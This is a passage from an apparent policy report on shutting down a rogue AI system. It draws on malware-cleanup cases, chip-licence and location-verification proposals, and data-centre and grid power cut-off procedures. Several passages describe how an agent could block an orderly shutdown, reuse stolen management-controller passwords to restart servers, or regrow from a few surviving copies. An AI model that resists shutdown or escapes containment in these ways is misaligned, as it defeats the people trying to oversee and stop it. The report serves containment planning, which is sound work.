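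Feldgoise and colleagues point out that before officials order a shutdown, they need to know who can carry it out and how to reach them. The developer can shut down a single commercial model, but shutting down 200 copies of an open model might require reaching 200 owners in dozens of countries, some of whom don't know their machines are involved.

### Removing software from other people's machines

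Defenders have faced this problem with ordinary malware for years. In the best-known cases, they could act on many machines at once only because the malware depended on something they could seize, or because they had legal power over the machines' owners.

The WannaCry ransomware worm began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within three days. Before encrypting a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and stopped if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $11, roughly seven hours after the attack began. He did this to track infections and learned only later that it had stopped the worm.

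The off switch did not repair infected machines or decrypt their files. It also did not protect computers that could not reach the domain, such as those whose traffic had to pass through a company proxy. Attackers tried to overload the domain so that the worm would start again. In December 2018, the firm that kept the domain running counted contacts from more than 630,000 IP addresses in one week, although one machine may use several addresses. New variants did not check the domain at all, and one of them stopped production at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

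The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Each infected machine used the date to calculate 250 new domain names a day and checked them for instructions, so the worm's operators needed to register only one of them. In February 2009, Microsoft announced what became known as the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies, researchers and domain registries. Its members calculated the same lists and registered or blocked the names first.

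The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April 2009, under more than 100 domain endings. The group persuaded the registries, many of them run by national organisations, to cooperate, and it largely kept the operators off the domains. But the new version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines, and the operators used this route to install more malware.

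The cleanup went badly, and millions of machines were still infected when the group reviewed its work in 2010. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million remained infected in 2015, and that national centres set up to help owners had made no visible difference. Infected machines disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. The operators had abandoned the worm by then, so many owners and internet providers had little reason to remove it.

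Police could do more against the Emotet malware because its operators controlled it through central servers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred of these servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million over the preceding nine months. German police used the captured servers to send the machines an update that cut them off from the criminals and then removed Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave owners three months to look for other intruders, which mattered because Emotet was mainly used to install other criminals' malware, and the update did not remove that. Emotet returned in November 2021 through TrickBot, one of those other programs.

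**SolarWinds and Ivanti.** In these two cases the US government could give orders to the owners. Intruders had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. On Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to report by noon the next day. The order came about nine months after the intruders began distributing the updates in March. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit.

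FireEye, the security firm that discovered the attack, worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to turn a domain that the back door contacted into an off switch for it. FireEye warned that this would not remove intruders who had already set up other ways in.

On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered agencies to apply a temporary fix within three days to Ivanti products that let staff log in to an office network from outside. On 31 January, it told them to disconnect the products by the end of 2 February. Between the two deadlines, from 23 to 26 January, intruders used an Ivanti product to enter a CISA system that held chemical companies' security information. Agencies could reconnect a device after resetting it, installing Ivanti's update and replacing the device's keys and passwords. At the end of February, CISA warned that an intruder might keep access even after a factory reset, which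 Ivanti disputed.

The deadlines are better documented than agencies' compliance with them. Agencies report their own progress to CISA and can report only on products they know they have. Neither order bound private companies, state governments or owners abroad.

| Case | What the response depended on | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | One domain name | Encrypted files, dormant infections, variants without the check |
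| Conficker, 2009 | Domain registries in many countries | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| Emotet, 2021 | Central command servers | Other malware, and Emotet itself returned within ten months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Legal power over agencies, and one domain name | Intruders with other ways in, private customers outside the order |
| Ivanti, 2024 | Legal power over agencies, and the vendor's update | Possible footholds after a reset |

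A copy of an open-weight AI model does not need to contact a domain, a command server or its developer. It can run on a server with no internet connection, and its developer cannot send it an update. Authorities would have to rely on their power over the computers' owners, which is slow to use and stops at national borders. They might also find a weak point in the software around the model if many copies used the same stolen account or message board.

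The owners of eight-accelerator servers are better able to deal with copies than many of Conficker's victims were to deal with the worm. Most of these servers belong to companies that keep track of them and employ people who can turn them off, whereas Conficker's victims included millions of home users who ignored warnings. If the large cloud companies cooperated, they could probably check their own machines within days. Copies would remain on desktops and on the machines of owners who did not cooperate.

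A few missed copies matter more with AI, however. Conficker's leftover machines were mostly harmless because nobody was giving them orders, but an agent with its own model can act without orders. If defenders removed 99% of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten doubled every day, there would be 1,000 again in less than a week. That rate assumes a steady supply of usable servers, which might be the hardest thing for the copies to get.

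### Building an off switch into the chips

Since the copies all need accelerators, some researchers have proposed building the control into these chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a design in which a chip needs a licence to operate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a chip without valid authorisation would not run, so refusing authorisation would cut off the computing an AI system needs.

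In such a scheme, an issuer signs a digital licence with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and the expiry date, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. To stop a copy, the issuer refuses to renew the licences of the chips it runs on, which requires neither access to the building nor its owner's cooperation.

This works faster with shorter licences. If licences last 30 days and the issuer decides at a random point in that period not to renew, the copy keeps running for another 15 days on average. With one-day licences, the average falls to 12 hours, but every licensed chip then depends on the issuer being available every day. If the issuer suffered an attack like the one on Co-op and needed two weeks to recover, hospitals and banks would lose their AI systems too, unless the chips had an emergency exception, which an attacker could try to exploit.

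A licence also identifies a chip, not the model running on it, so the issuer has to know which eight chips hold the copy. Otherwise it can stop only whole groups of chips, such as all those belonging to one customer or located in one country.

Location checks could supply part of the missing information. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long it takes to reply with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther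 away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler has to extract the chip's secret key or trick the software that uses it.

The method's developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks built into the hardware. It argues that software checks still deter smuggling, because a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That argument does not apply to containment, because someone hiding one copy of Mistral Large 4 has to fake the location of only eight chips.

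A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster with ties to China. For containment, the authorities would mainly use a list of chip locations to work out whom to call once other evidence pointed to a particular site.

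### What exists in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the bill that has come furthest in the United States, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chip as possible methods. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December.

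The bill would not create an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have the government later assess how to improve the security mechanisms, but the clause on kill switches would make it hard for those improvements to include a compulsory licence.

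| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips that can prove their identity | Exists, including on the H100 |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated, not required by law |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking software | Exists, and Nvidia will require it from some customers abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, expected to join the defence bill |
| Operating licence that stops a chip | Proposal, though similar technology exists in less secure forms |

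No AI chip on general sale is publicly known to stop working without a government-controlled licence. CNAS itself thinks current versions of the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

Nvidia opposes such a switch under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness that criminals or hostile states could learn to use. This is a serious objection to a licence that covers every chip, because whoever obtained the signing key could threaten to stop much of the world's AI computing at once. Splitting the key among several organisations would reduce the danger but slow down an emergency order.

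The objection is weaker against location checks, which only report where a chip is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November the company announced that neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, would have to use its tracking software if they operate outside the United States. Tracking therefore seems feasible at least for cooperative customers. The technology trade group ITI objects on commercial grounds, arguing in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would push foreign buyers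 towards other suppliers.

Those suppliers already matter for open models. Huawei has announced that its own systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American licensing rule would not apply to chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. The CNAS proposal therefore calls for countries with access to the technology to coordinate so that all leading chips have the mechanism.

The millions of chips already sold are a harder problem, because nobody can add a tamper-resistant licence to a finished chip. Nvidia could add software checks through updates, but owners could avoid them by keeping the old software. If every new chip needed a licence from January 2028 and chips lasted six years, unlicensed ones would remain in use until the end of 2033. The owners of some chips are also unknown. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that smugglers move tens of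 thousands of advanced chips a year past US export controls. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a single server with eight H200s could run Mistral Large 4.

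## Powering down a data centre

No government can yet switch off an AI chip remotely, but every chip stops when it loses power. Once investigators know which building holds a compromised system, the staff there can cut its electricity at several points. Engineers design data centres to keep running after a power failure at almost any of these points, so anyone shutting one down has to overcome these protections.

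### From the grid to the rack

The OVHcloud site in Strasbourg, which caught fire in March 2021, had a typical power supply. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the report of the French industrial accident investigators, describes two 20,000-volt grid lines, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries.

Electricity entering a data centre passes through transformers, which lower its voltage, and then switchgear, which consists of cabinets of large switches and circuit breakers that divide it among the buildings. If the grid supply fails, backup generators start automatically and usually take over within about a minute. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the servers running until then. It converts the incoming alternating current to direct current, which keeps its batteries charged, and then back to alternating current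 for the servers. When the input stops, the batteries supply the direct current without a break. Cables run from the UPS through smaller panels to the racks. Most servers have two power cords on separate supply paths, so they keep running if one is unplugged.

Opening the main breaker therefore disconnects only the grid. According to BEA-RI, making a data centre electrically dead also means disabling the generators and letting the batteries run down. The time the batteries last depends on the load:

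minutes on battery = 60 × stored energy (kWh) / load (kW)

Backup batteries holding 500 kilowatt-hours can run a data centre drawing 2,000 kilowatts for 15 minutes. If staff turn off three quarters of the servers but miss the one running the compromised AI, the load drops to 500 kilowatts and the batteries can keep that server running for an hour.

Staff can cut power without waiting for backup supplies to run out by opening the breakers between the UPS and the racks, because the grid, generators and batteries all feed in upstream. But a 100-megawatt site with fifty UPS units on each of its two supply paths would have 100 of these breakers. Two electricians working separately, at two minutes per breaker, would take 100 minutes to open them all. They would also have to check the bypass lines that carry power around a UPS during maintenance. Some newer racks have their own batteries, which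 keep the servers running for a few minutes after the last breaker opens.

### Emergency power-off buttons

A single press of an emergency power-off button can cut power to a computer room. The button typically sends a signal along dedicated wires that trips the breakers for the room, its cooling and its batteries. The generators may still start, but their electricity no longer reaches the room.

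Most US states base their electrical rules on the National Electrical Code. Article 645 of the code allows simpler wiring in computer rooms that meet certain conditions, including having a control that disconnects the room's electronic equipment and cooling. An operator that follows the code's general wiring rules instead does not need this control. Article 645 also waives the requirement for critical operations if the operator has fire detection and suppression, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff who are always available to guide firefighters.

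Many operators use one of these exceptions because people press the buttons by accident, sometimes mistaking them for a door release. Others put the button under a cover or give each zone its own. For containment, a button for each zone is better than one for the whole site, since it cuts off fewer unrelated customers.

### Remote shutdown

Operators can usually stop a server remotely. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. The controller stays on while the power cord is live, even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to request an orderly shutdown, in which the operating system closes its programs first, or to force the power off immediately. Many racks also have power strips with outlets that staff can switch remotely.

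An orderly shutdown passes through the operating system, so an agent that controls the operating system can block or delay it. A forced shutdown bypasses the operating system. But anyone with the controller's password can also turn the server back on, and an agent that has stolen administrators' credentials may have that password too.

Cloud operators use software that automatically restarts failed programs on other machines. If staff cut the power to a rack without first disabling this feature, the software may restart the compromised system in another building.

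### Orderly shutdown or sudden cut

Servers keep recent changes in memory before writing them to disk, and a sudden power cut erases any changes not yet written. Well-designed databases can recover from a log, but checking the data after a restart can take hours. Disks that have been spinning for years may also fail to start again.

On 15 October 2022, batteries caught fire beneath the data centre in Pangyo used by Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging service. The fire department cut power to the building, according to *Failure Event*, an entry in the battery accident database of EPRI, an electricity research institute. Kakao said the unexpected cut prevented it from carrying out data recovery.

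Restoring power carelessly can do more damage than cutting it. On 27 May 2017, an engineer disconnected the power at a British Airways data centre near Heathrow. According to an internal email published in the British press, this bypassed both the batteries and the generators. Someone restored the supply a few minutes later in an uncontrolled way, which damaged the equipment. The failure disrupted about 75,000 passengers' journeys, and the airline's parent company put the cost at about £80 million. The outage would have been a much smaller problem if staff had brought the systems back in stages.

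Cooling has to stop after the servers, or at the same time. Servers drawing one megawatt in a room with 1,000 cubic metres of air would warm it by about 0.8°C a second if the air absorbed all the heat. The racks and walls absorb much of it, so the real rise is slower, but the servers may still overheat within minutes. Most slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat destroys them. An operator that had lost every other control could stop its machines by turning off the cooling, at some risk of damage and fire.

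A sudden power cut does little damage to an AI model that only answers requests, because its weights are already on disk. A training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint. Responders also lose any evidence they have not yet copied from memory. If an agent is doing harm, though, forcing the power off is usually still the better choice.

### Strasbourg: two hours to make a site safe

During the OVHcloud data centre fire in Strasbourg, everyone involved wanted the power off. A guard and two technicians were on site, the utility responded within an hour, and firefighters needed the electricity cut before they could use large amounts of water. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the fire service's description of electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the room where the fire began.

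| Local time, 10 March 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVH disables backup power for the burning building |
| 01:28 | OVH disables backup power for the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | Utility disconnects the site remotely |
| 02:14 | Firefighters still find current in the burning building |
| About 02:30 | Site electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
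| 03:28 | Fire service records no current anywhere on the site |

The site became safe about 92 minutes after the order, or two and a half hours if the fire service's later entry is the right end point. By then fire had engulfed one building and was spreading to its neighbours.

BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no easily accessible switch to cut the whole supply. Its own substations were too close to the fire to use, and the utility had already declined to work on one of them because it belonged to OVH. The utility therefore had to disconnect both lines from further up the network. OVH's staff had to stop the generators from starting automatically, and nobody knew exactly how long the batteries would last. The batteries supplied power for roughly 20 minutes after the utility disconnected the lines.

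Staff could probably shut down a similar site faster if it were not on fire, because they could reach the substations. Better preparation would also help. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) pointed out that cutting a data centre's power directly affects thousands of customers, and said it had revised its shutdown procedures and was working on remote switches for individual zones.

The shutdown also affected equipment that the fire had not damaged. Data Center Knowledge reported that one of the four buildings was physically undamaged, but OVH did not expect to restore its power until 15 March, five days after the fire, or power to another building until 19 March.

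### Daejeon: three months to restore a government

The fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon began at about 20:20 on 26 September 2025, while contractors were moving old lithium-ion batteries. According to Talib (2025), in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, the batteries were within 60 centimetres of running servers. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that state auditors later found the contractors had not turned off the power to the battery rack. The data centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, for fear of damaging the network. Firefighters took nearly 22 hours to put the fire out.

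The fire destroyed 96 systems, and officials switched off another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Precautionary shutdowns thus accounted for 85% of the 647 systems in the first official count. They did not all come back quickly:

| Date | Days after the fire | Systems restored |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 73 of 647 |
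| 2 October | 6 | 110 of 647 (17%) |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 of 709 (50%) |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 (98%) |
| 30 December | 95 | All 709 |

The earliest figure comes from BEST Magazine, and the 17 October figure comes from Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*. Even if every system restored by then was among the 551, at least 194 of the 551 would still have been off after three weeks. The fire caused part of the delay, because specialists had to remove dust from the fifth-floor equipment before it could run again.

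Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* reports that the last 13 systems were to be restored at another centre, in Daegu. The newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* says this took until the end of December. Meanwhile, the outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings.

Officials permanently lost work files they had kept on G-Drive, a storage service that had no backup because it was large and slow. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* (2025) puts the loss at 858 terabytes, belonging to 125,000 users, although the government believed that final versions of its official reports survived elsewhere. A shutdown without a fire would have left the G-Drive files on their disks.

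The data centre's first estimate of the damage was 59.7 billion won, but the auditors estimated 351.1 billion, almost six times as much, because they included costs to society. An operator that considers only its own losses could likewise underestimate the harm to others from a deliberate shutdown.

### Shared buildings and services that move

A data centre usually serves many customers. According to BEA-RI, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point of the Strasbourg fire. Claims Journal (2021) names the French government, the Centre Pompidou museum and a cryptocurrency exchange among the customers that OVH told to activate their recovery plans.

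Some customers had little disruption. The travel company Kiwi.com had spread its database over 30 servers at three sites and lost the 10 in Strasbourg. ScyllaDB (2021), which supplied the database software, reports that the other 20 took over after a brief disturbance and that their load rose from about 25% to between 30% and 50%. Large AI services also run in several buildings, to serve more users and to survive such failures.

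In a simplified example, a compromised service runs on 100 servers spread evenly across five buildings, each holding 2,000 servers. Cutting the power to one building stops 20 of the service's servers and 1,980 unrelated ones. The service's other 80 servers keep running, and it may not even slow down. Stopping it completely by cutting power to whole buildings means turning off all 10,000 servers, 9,900 of them unrelated.

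### Physical damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon confirmed that drones had struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in places.

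On 1 March, objects struck an Amazon availability zone in the UAE, a group of one or more data centres with its own power supply. The fire department shut off both the building's power and its generators, according to an Amazon statement quoted by 404 Media. Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A public authority can therefore shut down a data centre on the spot and keep it off, at least during a fire.

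While the zone was still without power, Amazon reported that most services had moved their work away from it and were recovering (updates copied by the status tracker IsDown, 2026). Individual virtual machines and disks in the zone remained unavailable. After a second UAE zone was damaged, the third continued to operate normally, although some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two (updates preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026).

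The physical damage lasted far longer than Amazon first expected. On 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take at least a day. By 30 April the estimate was several months, and the database company MongoDB told its customers that they could neither change nor move their workloads there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones. It said most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

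Destroying a data centre would do little more to contain an AI system than turning off the building's power. Anyone with a copy of the weights elsewhere could start the system again, as Amazon's customers did with theirs. Customers without a second copy of their data would lose it permanently, and investigators would lose the evidence.

### When the operator cannot or will not help

A cooperative operator can carry out the most targeted shutdown. Its records link a customer's account to particular machines, so staff can stop the automatic restarts, isolate those machines, copy their memory and force them off. With trained staff on site, this could take minutes.

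An unwilling operator can withhold all of that information, and forcing it to act through the courts takes time. In a colocation data centre, the building's owner may be able to act without the tenant, because it controls the panels that feed each tenant's racks and can cut power to one tenant while leaving the others running. This would be the most precise measure available in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of a hacking firm, provided the owner knew which racks the firm rented and would risk a claim for breach of contract.

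If the data centre's operator can't be reached, the only person on site may be a guard, and some smaller data centres have no staff at night. Police could enter an unstaffed building, but they would need an electrician who knew its layout, because opening the wrong high-voltage switch can cause an arc that kills whoever opened it.

If an operator is locked out of its own systems, staff who are willing to cut the power may not know which machines to stop. If the software that assigns customers to servers is unavailable or gives false information, they might have to turn off a whole hall to be sure of stopping one rack. Physical security can also delay them. When Facebook lost its internal network for about six hours in October 2021, its engineers needed extra time to get past the security at its data centres. A regularly updated printed plan of the racks and a set of mechanical keys would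 address both problems cheaply.

### What works by hand

Staff can take each of these steps without a working network or management system:

| Action | What it stops | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug both power cords | One server | The service may run on others |
| Open a rack's breakers on both supply paths | One rack | Batteries inside the rack |
| Press a directly wired emergency power-off button | A room or zone | Many sites have none |
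| Open the breakers after the UPS | One or more halls | Bypass lines around the UPS |
| Press the generators' stop buttons or close their fuel valves | Backup generation | The grid still supplies the site |
| Open the main breaker | Grid supply | Generators and batteries take over |

Large breakers generally have a mechanical button that opens them even when their electronic controls have failed. To shut down a whole site, staff should disable the generators before they open the main breaker. OVH's team likewise disabled its generators before the utility cut the power. If nobody disables the generators, how long they can run matters most when the power is cut from outside the site.

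Staff also have to keep the power off. Many servers start automatically when electricity returns, and some large breakers have motors that let software close them. Electricians working on a circuit already prevent this by padlocking the breaker open and keeping the key.

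## Cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid

A utility can cut a data centre's grid supply from its own control room, whereas every method of switching the site off by hand needs someone inside the building. This makes cutting the supply attractive when the operator refuses to act or nobody can reach the building. It seldom stops the computers, though, because backup power keeps them running.

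### Who can open the breaker

A large data centre usually draws its power from high-voltage transmission lines through a nearby substation. The company that owns the lines can open the substation's breakers remotely. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, that company is Dominion Energy. PJM, the regional grid operator, balances supply and demand across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, and can instruct Dominion to disconnect customers in a grid emergency.

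When a line fails, the breakers open within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or at most a twentieth of a second. Finding the right breakers takes longer, because a large site often has more than one supply line and a line may also feed the neighbours. In Strasbourg, the utility disconnected OVH's site 52 minutes after the order to cut the power.

### Why the computers keep running

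A data centre's batteries and generators take over after a deliberate disconnection just as they do after a fault. *Incident Review*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes several designs. Some sites have central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others have small batteries in each rack. A third design uses a heavy flywheel to supply power while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

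Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes such a transfer in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He writes that there is often no bang or smoke and that the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

A data centre's backup generators can usually power the whole site. The BayNet reports that Virginia's environment agency has issued permits for 5,447 data centre generators in Loudoun County, which total more than 13.6 gigawatts. They average 2.5 megawatts each, so a 100-megawatt site would need 40 of them, plus spares.

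Some AI sites may be easier to stop. According to The Blaze's *Data centers are devouring the electrical grid*, operators of some of the highest-performing AI facilities have begun to leave out traditional backup power for their servers and rely on saved checkpoints instead. At such a site, opening the utility's breaker would stop the computers immediately. This arrangement suits training, which can resume from a checkpoint, better than a service that customers use around the clock. Responders would need to know in advance whether a site's servers have backup power.

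### How long the fuel lasts

Once the generators are running, the site's endurance depends on its fuel:

hours = stored fuel (litres) / (load (kW) × litres per kWh)

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity. It therefore burns about 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day.

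Fuel storage varies from site to site. Suppose this one stores 1.2 million litres, enough for two days at full load. A road tanker carrying 30,000 litres would add 72 minutes of running time, so the site would need 20 tankers a day to run indefinitely. With ten a day, the tanks would run dry after four days.

These figures change greatly if the operator turns off part of the site:

| Load | Fuel burned per day | Endurance without deliveries | Endurance with ten tankers a day |
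|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 600,000 litres | 2 days | 4 days |
| 50 MW | 300,000 litres | 4 days | No limit from fuel |
| 10 MW | 60,000 litres | 20 days | No limit from fuel |
| 1 MW | 6,000 litres | 200 days | No limit from fuel |

The longest times are upper limits, because generators often have separate tanks, so staff would have to move fuel between them, and engines that run for weeks need oil changes and repairs. But a compromised AI system may need only a small part of the building. A single eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, which takes some 60 litres of diesel a day, or three jerrycans. Stopping fuel deliveries would therefore work best against a system that needs most of the site, such as a large training run, and worst against a single copy whose operator is willing to switch everything else off.

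### Sites with their own power stations

Some data centres hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports two counts from 2026. The research firm Cleanview found 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, whose developers plan to build their own supply from gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Many would also use the grid. Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risk, counted 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts, that use on-site power as their main supply.

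Both figures count plans, and the energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of this capacity never to be built. Off-grid sites can also join the grid later, as the AI company xAI's Colossus 1 data centre did after first running on mobile gas turbines.

At a gas-powered site, the nearest equivalent to the utility's breaker is the valve on the gas pipeline. Closing it would stop the turbines quickly, because such sites rarely store much gas. But the site may also have backup diesel generators. Vantage, a data centre company, built gas turbines as the main supply for a site in Loudoun County after the utility, Dominion, said in 2022 that a grid connection could take up to three years. In July 2026 a power failure knocked out the site's main supply, and the backup generators ran for almost 24 hours. When a resident complained, the head of Virginia's environment agency replied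 that the agency had no authority to stop them, according to Northern Virginia Magazine.

Off-grid sites are also more fragile because a few turbines cannot absorb sudden changes in demand the way a large grid can. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* cites a study in which changes in load had to stay near 1% per second, because the generators' protection would treat a faster swing as a fault and disconnect the data centre. Batteries smooth out the swings, and spare turbines take over within minutes if one fails. A site whose batteries or control system fails might therefore shut down without any outside order, but responders cannot count on this happening.

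### What happened when data centres left the grid

Large numbers of data centres in northern Virginia have switched to backup power together several times. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

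In one event in Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load dropped off the grid. It involved 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the load. Many of the sites had controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. A similar event in February 2025 also took about 1,500 megawatts off the grid.

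The largest event so far began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026. Dominion's preliminary finding is that badly tightened bolts had caused a fitting to overheat, and a conductor on another 230,000-volt line pulled free. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power, the most PJM has recorded. The first 2,970 megawatts left the grid within half a minute of the fault. Losing that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. (The two amounts add up to slightly more than the total because the figures are approximate.) PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

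During the 2026 event, one data centre also fed current back into the broken line. Repair crews therefore can't assume a line is dead just because the utility has opened its own breakers.

The longest test of backup power came in the summer of 2025, when a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Virginia's environment agency said the data centres connected to the substation used backup power for "several days". County supervisor Mike Turner put the duration at four or five days in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. Most operators in the state had reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all of them lasting one to five hours. Sites with tanks like the one in the example would have needed fuel deliveries to run at full load for several days.

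Nearby residents complained about diesel fumes and a noise that one environmental campaigner compared to planes landing constantly for over 24 hours. Disconnecting a whole district of data centres would cause the same problems on a larger scale. A report for Virginia's legislature estimated that in the worst case, backup generators could release 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources in northern Virginia normally emit in a year.

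The operators in these cases wanted their computers to keep running, as a hostile operator would, but nobody was trying to block their fuel deliveries. The events are good evidence that a disconnection lasting hours or a few days will not stop a well-equipped site, but much weaker evidence of what would happen under a blockade.

### Why losing gigawatts at once endangers other customers

A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use. In North America, the generators on a grid turn in step to produce current at 60 hertz (cycles per second). If a large load disappears, the generators keep producing the same power for a moment, and the surplus makes them spin faster.

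Suppose that the generators running on a separate grid can supply 50,000 megawatts. Suppose also that their spinning parts store as much energy as they would produce in four seconds, which is 200,000 megawatt-seconds. If 4,000 megawatts of load vanishes, the surplus adds 4,000 megawatt-seconds of energy every second, or 2% of the store. Because this energy grows with the square of the speed, the machines speed up by about 1% a second:

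initial rise = 60 × 4,000 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.6 hertz per second

After half a second, the frequency has reached 60.3 hertz. The power stations' controls then start to reduce output, but stations already running at their minimum cannot reduce it further. Generators that spin too fast disconnect to avoid damage. If too many disconnect, the surplus turns into a shortage, the frequency falls, and automatic protection starts cutting off homes and businesses.

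The real increases in Virginia were much smaller, because PJM belongs to a far larger group of connected grids covering most of eastern North America. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz in 2024 and 60.092 hertz in 2026. The same loss would be more dangerous in Texas, which has a separate and much smaller grid.

Voltage was the more immediate problem in Virginia. Lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage, and in 2024 the voltage rose to 7% above normal in places. To lower it, operators switched off equipment that normally supports it. The second step in 2026 also shows that disconnecting some data centres can drive others off the grid, so an authority that cut off several large sites at once might lose more load than planned.

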